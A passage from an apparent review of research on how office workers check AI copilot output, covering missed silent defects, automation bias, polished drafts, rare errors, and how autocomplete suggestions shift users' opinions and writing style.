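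Visible failures were hard to miss because nobody could hand in a task until the checks passed. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%).

| What happened with the silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Participant checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Participant tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
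| Participant produced evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants did more than the minimum in 65 of the 71 tasks. Most of the misses, 28 of 43, came from the choice of test. In one task, the agent's code for keeping a running total of a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily expose this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In the emissions experiment, by contrast, the test was obvious (looking at the table), so people who failed mostly did so at a later step.

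Participants usually didn't realize they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.12 after a miss and 4.30 after a successful repair, so a manager would learn almost nothing by asking workers whether they were sure their work was right.

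Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task they got right. Participants also spent longer when they repaired a defect (10.8 minutes) than when they missed one (5.8 minutes), though some of that difference is presumably the time needed to make the repair.

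Eye tracking was a poor guide to whether participants resolved a defect. Across all silent-defect tasks, they fixed their gaze on fewer points per minute when they resolved the defect (147) than when they missed it (167), but the pattern reversed among the sixteen who had one success and one miss. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish the outcomes. Participants went without typing for 62% of the time on repaired tasks and 43% on missed ones, which fits the idea that they were reading or thinking during the pauses, so a person who looks busy with a document is not necessarily checking it.

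Success rose with skill in Python but had no measurable association with experience using AI agents. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the second round they resolved 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They recognised more defects without checking more often (about 91% went beyond the required checks in both rounds). Practice may explain part of the improvement. A visible failure might also have briefly sharpened people's attention. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this is weak evidence at best.

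How much of this applies to office work depends on the type of file. A spreadsheet is fairly close to a program, so a worker can do the equivalent of the refund test by changing an input and checking that the total changes as it should. Letters and meeting summaries can't be tested this way. The 39% is an average over six planted defects, whose individual rates ranged from 8% to 75%, and a different set could have given a very different average. The breakdown of where people failed is probably more reliable.

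### What people report about their own checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. Each person described three tasks in detail, giving 936 usable examples. Respondents reported thinking critically in 555 of these (59%).

Workers' odds of reporting critical thinking were about half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale (the log-odds coefficient was −0.69, and e^−0.69 is about 0.5). The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task. Lee and colleagues say their analysis doesn't establish causation. Someone who chooses to use AI for easy tasks may sensibly trust it more and think less about the result.

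In their own words, 125 respondents described checking the output against clear criteria, such as whether it followed the request or whether the code ran, and 114 described comparing it with outside sources or their own knowledge. Only 23 mentioned looking up the sources that the AI had cited. Fifty-eight described trouble inspecting the output, for instance because they didn't know the subject well enough, which was also the difficulty with the BlackBerry figure. These counts include only people who happened to mention each point, so they don't show how common each behaviour was.

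The 59% includes more than checking AI output, because respondents could count setting a goal or rewording a prompt as critical thinking. They also chose which tasks to describe. Lee and colleagues found that some respondents confused putting less effort into a task with putting less effort into thinking critically about it.

The more basic problem is that nobody can report an error they missed. Had Dissanayake and colleagues simply asked whether people checked the agent's work, participants could truthfully have said yes for 65 of the 71 silent defects, although they fixed only 28. The survey tells us when people believe that they are exercising judgement. It can't tell us whether the judgement was any good. (It also deals mainly with ChatGPT, which 97% of respondents used; 19% used Copilot inside Microsoft's products.)

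People can be wrong even about how much they edit. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), half of the software developers surveyed said AI hadn't changed how often they edited their code. In activity logs, deletions rose by an average of 102 a month among AI users and by about 8 among non-users. A deletion isn't necessarily a correction, but one might have expected people to notice a change of that size.

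Interviews give a better picture of what checking consists of. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers put effort into instructions and plans before an agent started, rarely watched it while it worked, and did most of their checking afterwards. To get through that review, they relied on four shortcuts:

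- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the output, or the agent's summary of it, for anything odd.
- In areas they didn't know, they trusted the agent.

Each has an office counterpart. A worker who approved an Autopilot's plan in March may assume in June that it kept to the plan. A workbook with no #REF! errors can still be wrong, just as a program that passes its tests can still have bugs. Excessive trust is hardest to correct in unfamiliar areas, because reading more carefully doesn't supply the missing knowledge. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said "I reviewed every line and they looked legit".

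Another participant did read and approve every line of code for serious software, partly because colleagues would ask how it worked. Several were much more relaxed about prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair, since reading everything would take up much of the time the agent saves. But interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Some developers also said they had to review the code again after every correction, because the agent might have changed something else. A worker who asks a copilot to fix January's cost has the same reason to recheck the other months.

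### What logs show about editing and approval

There is little logged data on office copilots. The closest comes from *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* (2026), by the Microsoft researchers Verma and Counts. They sampled 50,000 US Word users who had used Copilot in June 2025, and had a language model classify what these users did in the half hour before and after keeping its output. Editing the content was the most common activity, at 15% both before and after. Formatting took a larger share afterwards, perhaps because people were making the new text match the rest of the document.

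Content editing did not rise after people accepted Copilot's text, but this doesn't show that they left it unchecked. The logs contain no document text, so the edits could have been to Copilot's paragraph or to a different page, and someone who reads a paragraph carefully and finds it fine leaves almost no trace. The analysis also starts from output that users kept. It doesn't report how often people discarded suggestions or later undid changes.

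*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports on a security operations centre, the team that handles an organisation's security alerts. An AI assistant drafted the report that closes each case, and the researchers measured how much of the draft remained in 108 final reports. The median was 96.7% and the mean 85.5%. Analysts seldom edited the drafts, and in 69 cases they kept at least 90% of the text. The mean is lower than the median because a smaller group of cases clustered around 50%, which on this measure means the analyst wrote the report from scratch. When analysts used only part of a draft, they most often removed the recommended action and left the analysis unchanged.

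Accepting or rejecting a draft as a whole suits errors that spoil the whole draft, but it works poorly for a copilot's typical silent error, which is one wrong figure in an otherwise decent document. Accepting a draft unchanged may still be good reviewing, since a sound draft needs no changes.

Editing habits also vary within the same job. In *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026), 65% of the 20 counsellors interviewed described usually or always editing the AI's suggested replies, 50% described sometimes editing them, and 35% described rarely editing them. These categories overlap because some counsellors described more than one habit, which a single edit rate per person would hide.

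Almost none of these data separate requested from unprompted help. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) is an exception. It describes a trial of a shared editor in which AI agents could reply to people's comments or start their own. Users accepted 136 suggestions that answered a human comment, after 22 minutes on average. They accepted only 16 from comments the AI had started, after 40 seconds on average and never after much more than two minutes. A few suggestions that waited for many hours raise the 22-minute average, and quick acceptance could just mean that a suggestion was trivial. Still, the figures fit the worry that people who accept unprompted work give it little thought, and they are a reason to measure this properly in products such as Autopilot.

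Usage data in *PaperDebugger* (2025) show that people using a plug-in for academic writing frequently inspected the marked changes before applying them. The data do not show whether these users would have recognised a mistake.

### Which errors people catch

Office workers very probably check well enough to catch obvious failures, such as a missing file or an error message, but probably not well enough to catch most errors that give no warning. Nobody seems to have measured how often workers detect such errors when using an office copilot in ordinary work, so this estimate has to rest on evidence from similar kinds of work.

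People are best at catching errors they can find by comparing two things in front of them. If the reply to the supplier wrongly says 12,000 cartons and the agreement is open beside it, workers would probably catch the error about as often as they catch misspelt figures, which is 82% of the time. The rate would probably be lower for workers who don't open the agreement. A price copied from the wrong row would be slightly harder to catch.

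A yearly total that leaves out January is more like the silent defects in the programming tasks, because someone has to think of a test to expose the omission. The unstated assumption about tax is like the rule errors in the emissions tables. A bookkeeper would catch that assumption more often than an online worker would, but the colleague who asked a copilot to update the budget may not be a bookkeeper.

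None of these studies reports how often people notice missing passages or invented details. This is a large gap because the best evidence on checking concerns numbers and code, and people mostly ask Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat for other things. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), an analysis of what people ask that assistant to do, found that editing text made up almost a quarter of use and data analysis 1.5%.

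Some errors, such as bias, show up only across many outputs. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between job candidates with and without simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, their choices showed little bias. When the recommendations were severely biased, people followed them around 90% of the time. Each recommendation could look defensible by itself, so a reviewer who approves them one at a time has little chance of seeing the pattern.

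Whether a detection rate is good enough also depends on how much a worker has to review. Microsoft's Ignite demonstration showed a queue of 40 prepared replies. If two of them contain an error, a reviewer with a two-thirds chance of catching each error, roughly the average for the four wrong figures in the emissions experiment, will let at least one wrong reply go out 56% of the time.

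## Why people accept wrong output

Psychologists studied this problem in aviation long before office copilots existed. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center and Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago studied how people respond when a cockpit computer, installed partly to reduce human error, makes a mistake. They called overreliance on the computer automation bias and divided the resulting mistakes into two types.

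A *commission error* is acting on a wrong suggestion without checking it against other information, or even when other information contradicts it. For example, a worker approves a prepared reply that accepts a new price of €4.60 per carton, although the purchase agreement fixes the price until June. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, the copilot leaves the supplier's email out of the day's overview, and the worker, who has stopped reading the inbox, learns about the new price from the February invoice. Approval buttons and marked changes can help only with commission errors, because there is nothing to approve when the copilot has left out an email.

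In *Automation*, a 1998 report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that measured how people respond when an automated aid misses an event and when it gives a wrong instruction. Eighty students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and some gauges, and they had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

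Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, and only one student never did. On average, students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when it was 94%.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed this research in 2010, put more weight on attention. They argued that people monitor an automated system least when other tasks compete for their attention. This fits the experiment, in which the joystick task never stopped, and would also fit an office worker who approves replies during a meeting.

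### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026) tested something closer to a copilot in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants solved seven puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI access could open a chat with GPT-4o next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, with a short justification, to others.

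In the first experiment, 359 people took part in a laboratory:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

People's accuracy rose by 25 points when the AI was right and fell by 14 points (15 in the paper's abstract) when it was wrong. Access to the AI also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

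When participants opened the chat and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. They opened the chat on only 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles. Some of them would have made the same mistake without AI, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people tend to think of by themselves, and participants without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong.

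The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm the AI did. If the chat had no effect when people left it unopened, the whole 14-point fall came from the 53% of puzzles where they opened it. Accuracy on those puzzles would then have fallen by about 27 points, which is a large effect but far below 80%.

The third experiment tested whether people would do better if they had a reason to be careful. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. Among participants who opened the chat, this group rejected 42% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because the same people received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't show which of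 them helped.

The package also did less to reduce the harm from wrong advice than the doubled rejection rate suggests. Each participant solved one puzzle without the chat, and on that puzzle the package raised accuracy from 42% to 64%. On puzzles where the AI was wrong, it raised accuracy from 31% to 46%. The gap between working alone and working with a wrong AI was therefore about 12 points in the control group and 19 in the paid group. People tried harder on everything, but a wrong answer from the AI still pulled them down. (With only one unaided puzzle per person, the exact size of the gap is uncertain.)

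In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw says the experiments isolate the effect under controlled conditions and don't cover all the ways people use AI in everyday life. Unlike the riddles in the experiments, a budget sheet isn't designed to suggest a tempting wrong answer, and a bookkeeper has more information to draw on than a participant solving a riddle.

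### Giving up on "I don't know"

A worker who isn't sure about a copilot's answer can also leave the question open and ask a colleague. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this choice, with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The AI advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a model the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time. Some stronger models often got most of them right, so the results show how people react to wrong advice, not how often AI gives it.

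In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 3%. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, people with no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Their average confidence, which only one experiment measured, was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Because people got fewer questions right with AI, some must have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right.

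Small financial stakes helped a little. In the third main study, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and saw a reminder of this with every question. With AI available, the stakes raised right answers from 11% to 16% and "I don't know" from 2% to 8%. But people with the same stakes and no AI said "I don't know" to 41% of the questions. At these rates, a participant with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions and one without AI lost about 3 cents, while someone who said "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing.

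In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without a request, much as a prepared reply does in a copilot. With no money at stake, "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1% and right answers from 27% to 7%. Advice can evidently displace people's own judgement even when they don't seek it. The effect was about the same as in the previous experiment, where people requested the advice, so this isn't evidence that unrequested advice is more dangerous.

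### Saved effort and past success

Accepting a finished answer takes less work than producing or checking one. In the puzzle experiments, people who enjoy demanding thinking lost less accuracy to wrong advice, as one would expect if effort matters. Whether anyone will notice an error matters too. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions a March 2026 paper on service workers who neglected to validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

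But people don't necessarily feel that they are saving effort. The students in Skitka's study rated the task as equally difficult, and their effort as equally high, with and without the aid. A worker who has stopped checking properly may still feel that they worked hard.

People also accept wrong output because the tool's past successes have led them to trust it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

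People bid only 6 cents less after seeing five errors than after seeing one. For someone who expected the tool to keep the same success rate, the break-even price would have fallen by 20 cents, from 45 to 25. People had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their own ability probably affected the bids too. Errors on simple diagrams didn't reduce bids significantly more than errors on complex ones. The bids measure how much people wanted to use the tool, not how carefully they would have checked it.

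In that experiment, participants saw every error, but office workers see only the errors that someone catches. If a copilot gets ten of 100 invoices wrong and a reviewer catches six, the reviewer will think its error rate is 6% rather than 10%. Someone who doesn't check at all may think it is never wrong. Poor checking therefore helps sustain workers' trust in the copilot, and that trust leads them to check poorly.

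### Polished drafts

Copilots produce confident, well-formatted text whether or not the content is any good. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, tested the effect of this polish on 903 knowledge workers. Each reviewed a colleague's proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two basic flaws. It described a self-help website without a plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the number of requests. Some workers saw rough notes, and others saw a version that AI had tidied up.

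Reviewers of the polished version were 22% less likely to flag the first flaw and 15% less likely to flag the second. Atlassian doesn't give the detection rates, so the 22% drop could be from 50% to 39% or from 10% to about 8%.

These reviewers spent 62% more time on the document, partly because they read it 31% more slowly and probably also because the polished version was longer. Laziness therefore isn't a good explanation. It seems more likely that the polish changed what reviewers thought their job was. They were 2.5 times as likely to rate the draft as highly finalised and 18% less willing to give feedback. Someone who thinks a proposal is nearly finished may look for small improvements and never ask whether the plan makes sense.

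A third group saw the polished version with the line "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback. The share who rated it as highly finalised dropped from 37% to 21%, and willingness to criticise returned to the level for rough notes. According to Atlassian, the label almost entirely cancels the effect of polish. But Atlassian gives figures for this group only on finality, willingness to criticise and perceived effort, not on how many flaws people found, which is the outcome that matters most. The request for feedback might also have worked without the label. Atlassian's customers write documents in its software, so the company has an interest in concluding that they can keep polishing drafts with AI if they label them as early drafts.

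Polish made little difference to how well managers and people over 45 caught errors, but entry-level staff and people under 30 caught far fewer when the output was polished. Their own work is also the most likely to need review by someone else.

The experiment applies best to workers who receive a colleague's document. Polish used to be a reasonable sign of care because it took time. Reviewers of the polished draft were 1.7 times as likely to agree that its author had put in a lot of effort. The effect may be weaker on workers who generate the text themselves, because they know it took seconds.

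### Time pressure

The evidence that people accept more wrong answers when they are in a hurry is weaker than one might expect. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle and others had no limit. Those who opened the chat followed its wrong answers 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it. People with the limit didn't open the chat more often, either.

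The time limit made people less accurate. On puzzles without AI, accuracy was 33% with the limit and 47% without it. Among regular users of the chat, accuracy on puzzles where the AI was wrong was 12% with the limit and 20% without it. Part of the reason is that people who rejected a wrong answer often had no time to find the right one, and unfinished puzzles also counted as wrong. Regular users who got right answers from the AI still scored 71% under the limit, far better than people working alone, so when the chat was right, it was most useful to people in a hurry.

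*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports similar results for an older kind of AI advice. Participants who saw the AI's advice first had an over-reliance score of 0.51 without time pressure and 0.56 with it. The standard error on each score was 0.05, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

These experiments don't show that deadlines are harmless in an office. A countdown makes people answer one puzzle quickly, but a worker with 40 prepared replies must first decide which ones to check. Time pressure may cause most of its harm at that earlier step, which the experiments barely tested.

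### Rare errors

As copilots improve, reviewers will come across fewer mistakes, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. The best evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the target appeared. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the images and 30% of targets that appeared in 1% of them.

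Trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible to this low-prevalence effect, as well as students in laboratories. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), drivers also notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare, and researchers have found the effect hard to reduce. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse it as a shift in people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before they report a target. On this view, a reviewer who has approved 200 correct replies could notice something odd in the next one and approve it anyway, because the earlier replies were all fine.

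Fewer errors can get through even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. At Wolfe's miss rates, reviewers checking 1,000 documents would miss 35 errors if half the documents contained one (7% of 500), but only three if 1% did (30% of ten). Better AI still leaves the firm with far fewer mistakes, but the firm can't rely on reviewers to catch the same share of those that remain.

Nobody seems to have varied how rare an office AI's errors are and measured the share that people catch. Anthis and colleagues varied the error rate, but only between 10% and 50%, and they measured bids rather than the share of errors caught. In the flight experiment, the aid rarely failed and people missed many of the failures, but the failure rate was the same for everyone. Most experiments with generative AI use very high error rates. The AI was wrong on about half of the puzzles, nearly all of the film questions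 and more than half of the scored emissions figures. If rarity affects office reviewers as it affects airport screeners, people would catch a smaller share of errors from a copilot that is usually right than they did in these experiments.

The effect may not fully carry over to office documents. A screener knows what a gun looks like and searches for it in a picture, while a worker often doesn't know what kind of error to expect. Workers also have more time and more ways to check a document.

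### When it makes sense to defer

If a copilot copies 98 of 100 figures correctly and a worker doing the job by hand gets 95 right, a worker who accepts everything will make fewer errors than one who redoes everything. Letting one of the copilot's two wrong figures through is therefore not necessarily a sign of bias. Shaw and Nave accept this point and write that what they call cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Alberdi et al. (2009) make a related objection to the term "over-reliance". They argue that it misdescribes the causes of some errors with alerting systems and encourages remedies, such as training, that don't address all of them.

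Accepting an error doesn't by itself show bias. How much people rely on a system should depend on how much harm an error would do and how much work a check takes. They should also rely on it less when they have evidence that it is unreliable or can easily find evidence that contradicts its output. To demonstrate bias, an experiment has to give people such evidence and show that they don't use it.

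The film experiments don't meet this standard, although Marcoccia and colleagues designed them to. They argue that deferring to the AI can't have been sensible because it was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone who is 40% sure of an answer, and whose experience suggests that chatbots get 80% of such questions right, should switch to the chatbot's answer. The experiments show how thoroughly an AI's answer can displace people's own judgement, which is worrying, but they don't show that these people were being unreasonable. The researchers also acknowledge that it is untested whether the effect is as large when the AI is usually right.

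The puzzle experiments come closer to measuring unreasonable trust, because participants could work out the answers themselves, and those who received feedback could also discover that the AI was often wrong. When participants opened the chat, they still followed 58% of its wrong answers. Some of those answers came before they had seen many failures, so following the AI was probably reasonable in some of these cases.

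The flight experiment is the clearest case. The students knew that the gauges were always right and could have checked them at a glance, but they followed the aid's wrong instructions 65% of the time. They were also no better at tracking the target with the joystick than students without the aid, so any attention they saved by not checking the gauges had no measurable benefit there.

Those students also responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 of 100 compared with 83.7 for the group without the aid. They got about 11 more events right where the aid worked and about six fewer where it failed. Using the aid was sensible, but the way they used it lost them more than half of the possible gain.

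An assistant's average record is also a poor guide when it refers only the hard cases to people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people the 122 test questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it had answered wrongly. People who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. An agent that handles routine purchasing and asks for a decision only when it is unsure creates the same situation. Its user may have good reason to trust its work in general but much less reason to trust the option it recommends when it asks for a decision.

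## How suggested text changes what people write and think

A worker answering the supplier's email types "Thank you for", and the copilot suggests "letting us know about the new price" in grey. This implies that the new price is settled, when the worker might have been about to write that the purchase agreement fixes the old one until June. Comparing the reply with the supplier's email won't reveal a problem, because nothing in the suggested phrase is false.

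Researchers have studied sentence completions and ready-made replies more than anything else an AI copilot does without being asked, though mostly in experiments with mock email programs.

### What happens when a suggestion appears

A completion usually appears when the writer pauses, which is also when people work out what to say next. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just used AI completions to write a short opinion piece about social media. The interviewer replayed each session and asked what the person had been thinking. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

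When a suggestion appeared, participants tended to ask themselves whether they agreed with it, which took less effort than deciding what they thought. Many accepted anything they didn't disagree with. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions that criticized it because they "weren't wrong". After a few good suggestions, another began accepting them without reading to the end. Rejected suggestions also affected what people wrote, since some wrote about the same topic to argue against them.

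Once a writer accepts a suggestion with a keystroke, the grey text looks like everything else on the page. Participants felt in control because they could delete or rewrite anything, but they had no say in which ideas the assistant offered.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment. People whose assistant favoured social media wrote more about global connections, and people whose assistant criticised it wrote more about addiction and bullying. People without AI covered a wider range of topics. Within the AI groups, people also wrote more about the topics that came up most in their suggestions, but this is weaker evidence of influence because the model continues what the person has typed, so somebody who mentions bullying will get more suggestions about it.

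### Changed opinions

The logs came from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether an assistant that favors one side of an issue changes its users' opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without an assistant. The others got suggested text from GPT-3, an early large language model, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

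People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue its side in a given sentence. The average text moved by 0.5 standard deviations, or half the typical spread between people's texts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The assistants shifted these survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, less than half their effect on the writing.

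Copying doesn't fully explain the result, since participants typed 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Few noticed the slant: only 10% of people who shared the view the assistant was promoting found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues published two further experiments in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those whose completions favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view on a five-point scale than people who wrote without AI help. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions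 moved less, so the information in the completions does not fully explain the shift.

About 30% of participants accepted no suggested text, but according to Dolan, their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci put it a little more carefully in the interview, saying that opinions shifted "even including" these people and that seeing the suggestions "may be enough" to shift them.

Unlike the 2023 experiment, the second experiment measured participants' opinions weeks before the writing task. People wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their opinions again moved towards the assistant's, while the control group's did not change. The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias beforehand and told others straight afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift.

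People do seem to rely less on an assistant's suggestions after one kind of notice, a simple overview of the assistant's biases (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*). The notice may not protect their opinions, though, if suggestions also influence people who accept none of them.

It is still unclear why suggested text changes people's opinions. People may infer what they believe from what they have just written, or adjust their beliefs to match it. They may also find the assistant's arguments easiest to remember when they answer the survey.

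### Does an ordinary assistant do the same?

Maintaining these assistants' deliberate slant took some work. Jakesch and colleagues found in early trials that when people argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3's suggestions did too. The researchers therefore inserted a second hidden instruction just before the latest sentence to push the model back to its assigned opinion. An office copilot presumably has no such instruction, so a worker who has already typed that the agreement fixes the carton price will probably get a suggestion that continues the objection.

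Even an assistant with no deliberate slant has to suggest something when there is little text to follow. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested a neutral assistant with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. When Indian participants began to write about their favourite food, the assistant first suggested pizza or sushi, and for a favourite festival it suggested Christmas. The suggestions adapted once the text contained Indian details, so the default suggestions probably matter most in the first few words.

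The tasks were also short, and strangers did them for money. In the 2023 experiment, the effect on the writing was almost twice as large among people who finished in under 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes. Haste may explain part of the effect, although accepting more suggestions also makes people finish sooner. It doesn't explain all of it, because the slower group still showed an effect of 0.34.

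Nobody knows how long the changes last. Both teams measured opinions soon after people finished writing, so the shift might be gone by the next day. Small shifts might also add up for office workers who see suggestions every day for years, but no experiment has tested this.

The topic also matters. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* suggests that the influence may not matter much in a banal email, which seems right for most office messages. The influence is harder to dismiss when the text is a judgement about a person. The University of Chicago's *Who Gets Hired, Paid, and Liked?* describes an experiment in which 672 people read two closely matched résumés, from "Jennifer" and "John", for a financial analyst job. They then evaluated both candidates from memory, with suggested completions to help.

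When the suggestions about Jennifer were neutral or stressed her warmth, participants recommended a lower salary for her than for John. When they stressed competence, with phrases such as "analytical and logical approach", the gap largely disappeared. Participants also trusted her more as a leader, but they were less likely to say they would enjoy working with her. Most people would welcome a smaller pay gap, so influence from suggested text isn't always harmful. It does mean that whoever configures the suggestions has some influence over salaries, probably without the manager noticing. (The effect may be smaller when a manager can reopen the résumé.)

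### Convergence of style

Agarwal and colleagues were mainly interested in style. Their participants wrote four short texts in English, including an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. AI made Indian and American texts more similar, raising their similarity score from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning (effect size 0.44). The suggestions moved Indian writers towards the way Americans write unaided (0.22) more than they moved Americans towards unaided Indian writing (0.12), though both effects are small. The statistical test treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent when they came from only 118 people, so these results are less certain than they look.

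A program trained to tell which country the writer of a leave email came from was right 83% of the time when people wrote without AI and 60% when they wrote with it. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time, so the suggestions removed most of the differences between countries that the program could detect.

Whole drafts can change style even more. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to real office email. In it, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a boss in their own language: one alone, one with a direct AI draft available and one with a deferential AI draft full of apologies available. They had to click a button to see the draft, so they requested the help, but the complete drafts were much like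 what a copilot prepares in advance. The researchers counted expressions of deference and indirectness per 100 words and compared each assisted email with the one the same person had written alone.

| | Change with the direct draft | Change with the deferential draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American participants | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture, but a simpler explanation is that people kept most of whatever draft they got. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the final email came from the draft, so a draft further from someone's usual style inevitably produced a bigger change. Japanese participants in fact kept slightly less of the direct draft than of the deferential one.

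The experiment probably overstates the change in ordinary use. The researchers chose the drafts that differed most in style, nobody sent the emails, and the analysis left out people who hadn't opened both drafts. Those people were mostly American (36% of the American participants skipped at least one draft, compared with 3% of the Japanese). Some of those who opened neither said they wanted to express what they really felt or didn't trust AI with delicate matters. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment inside people's own email programs.

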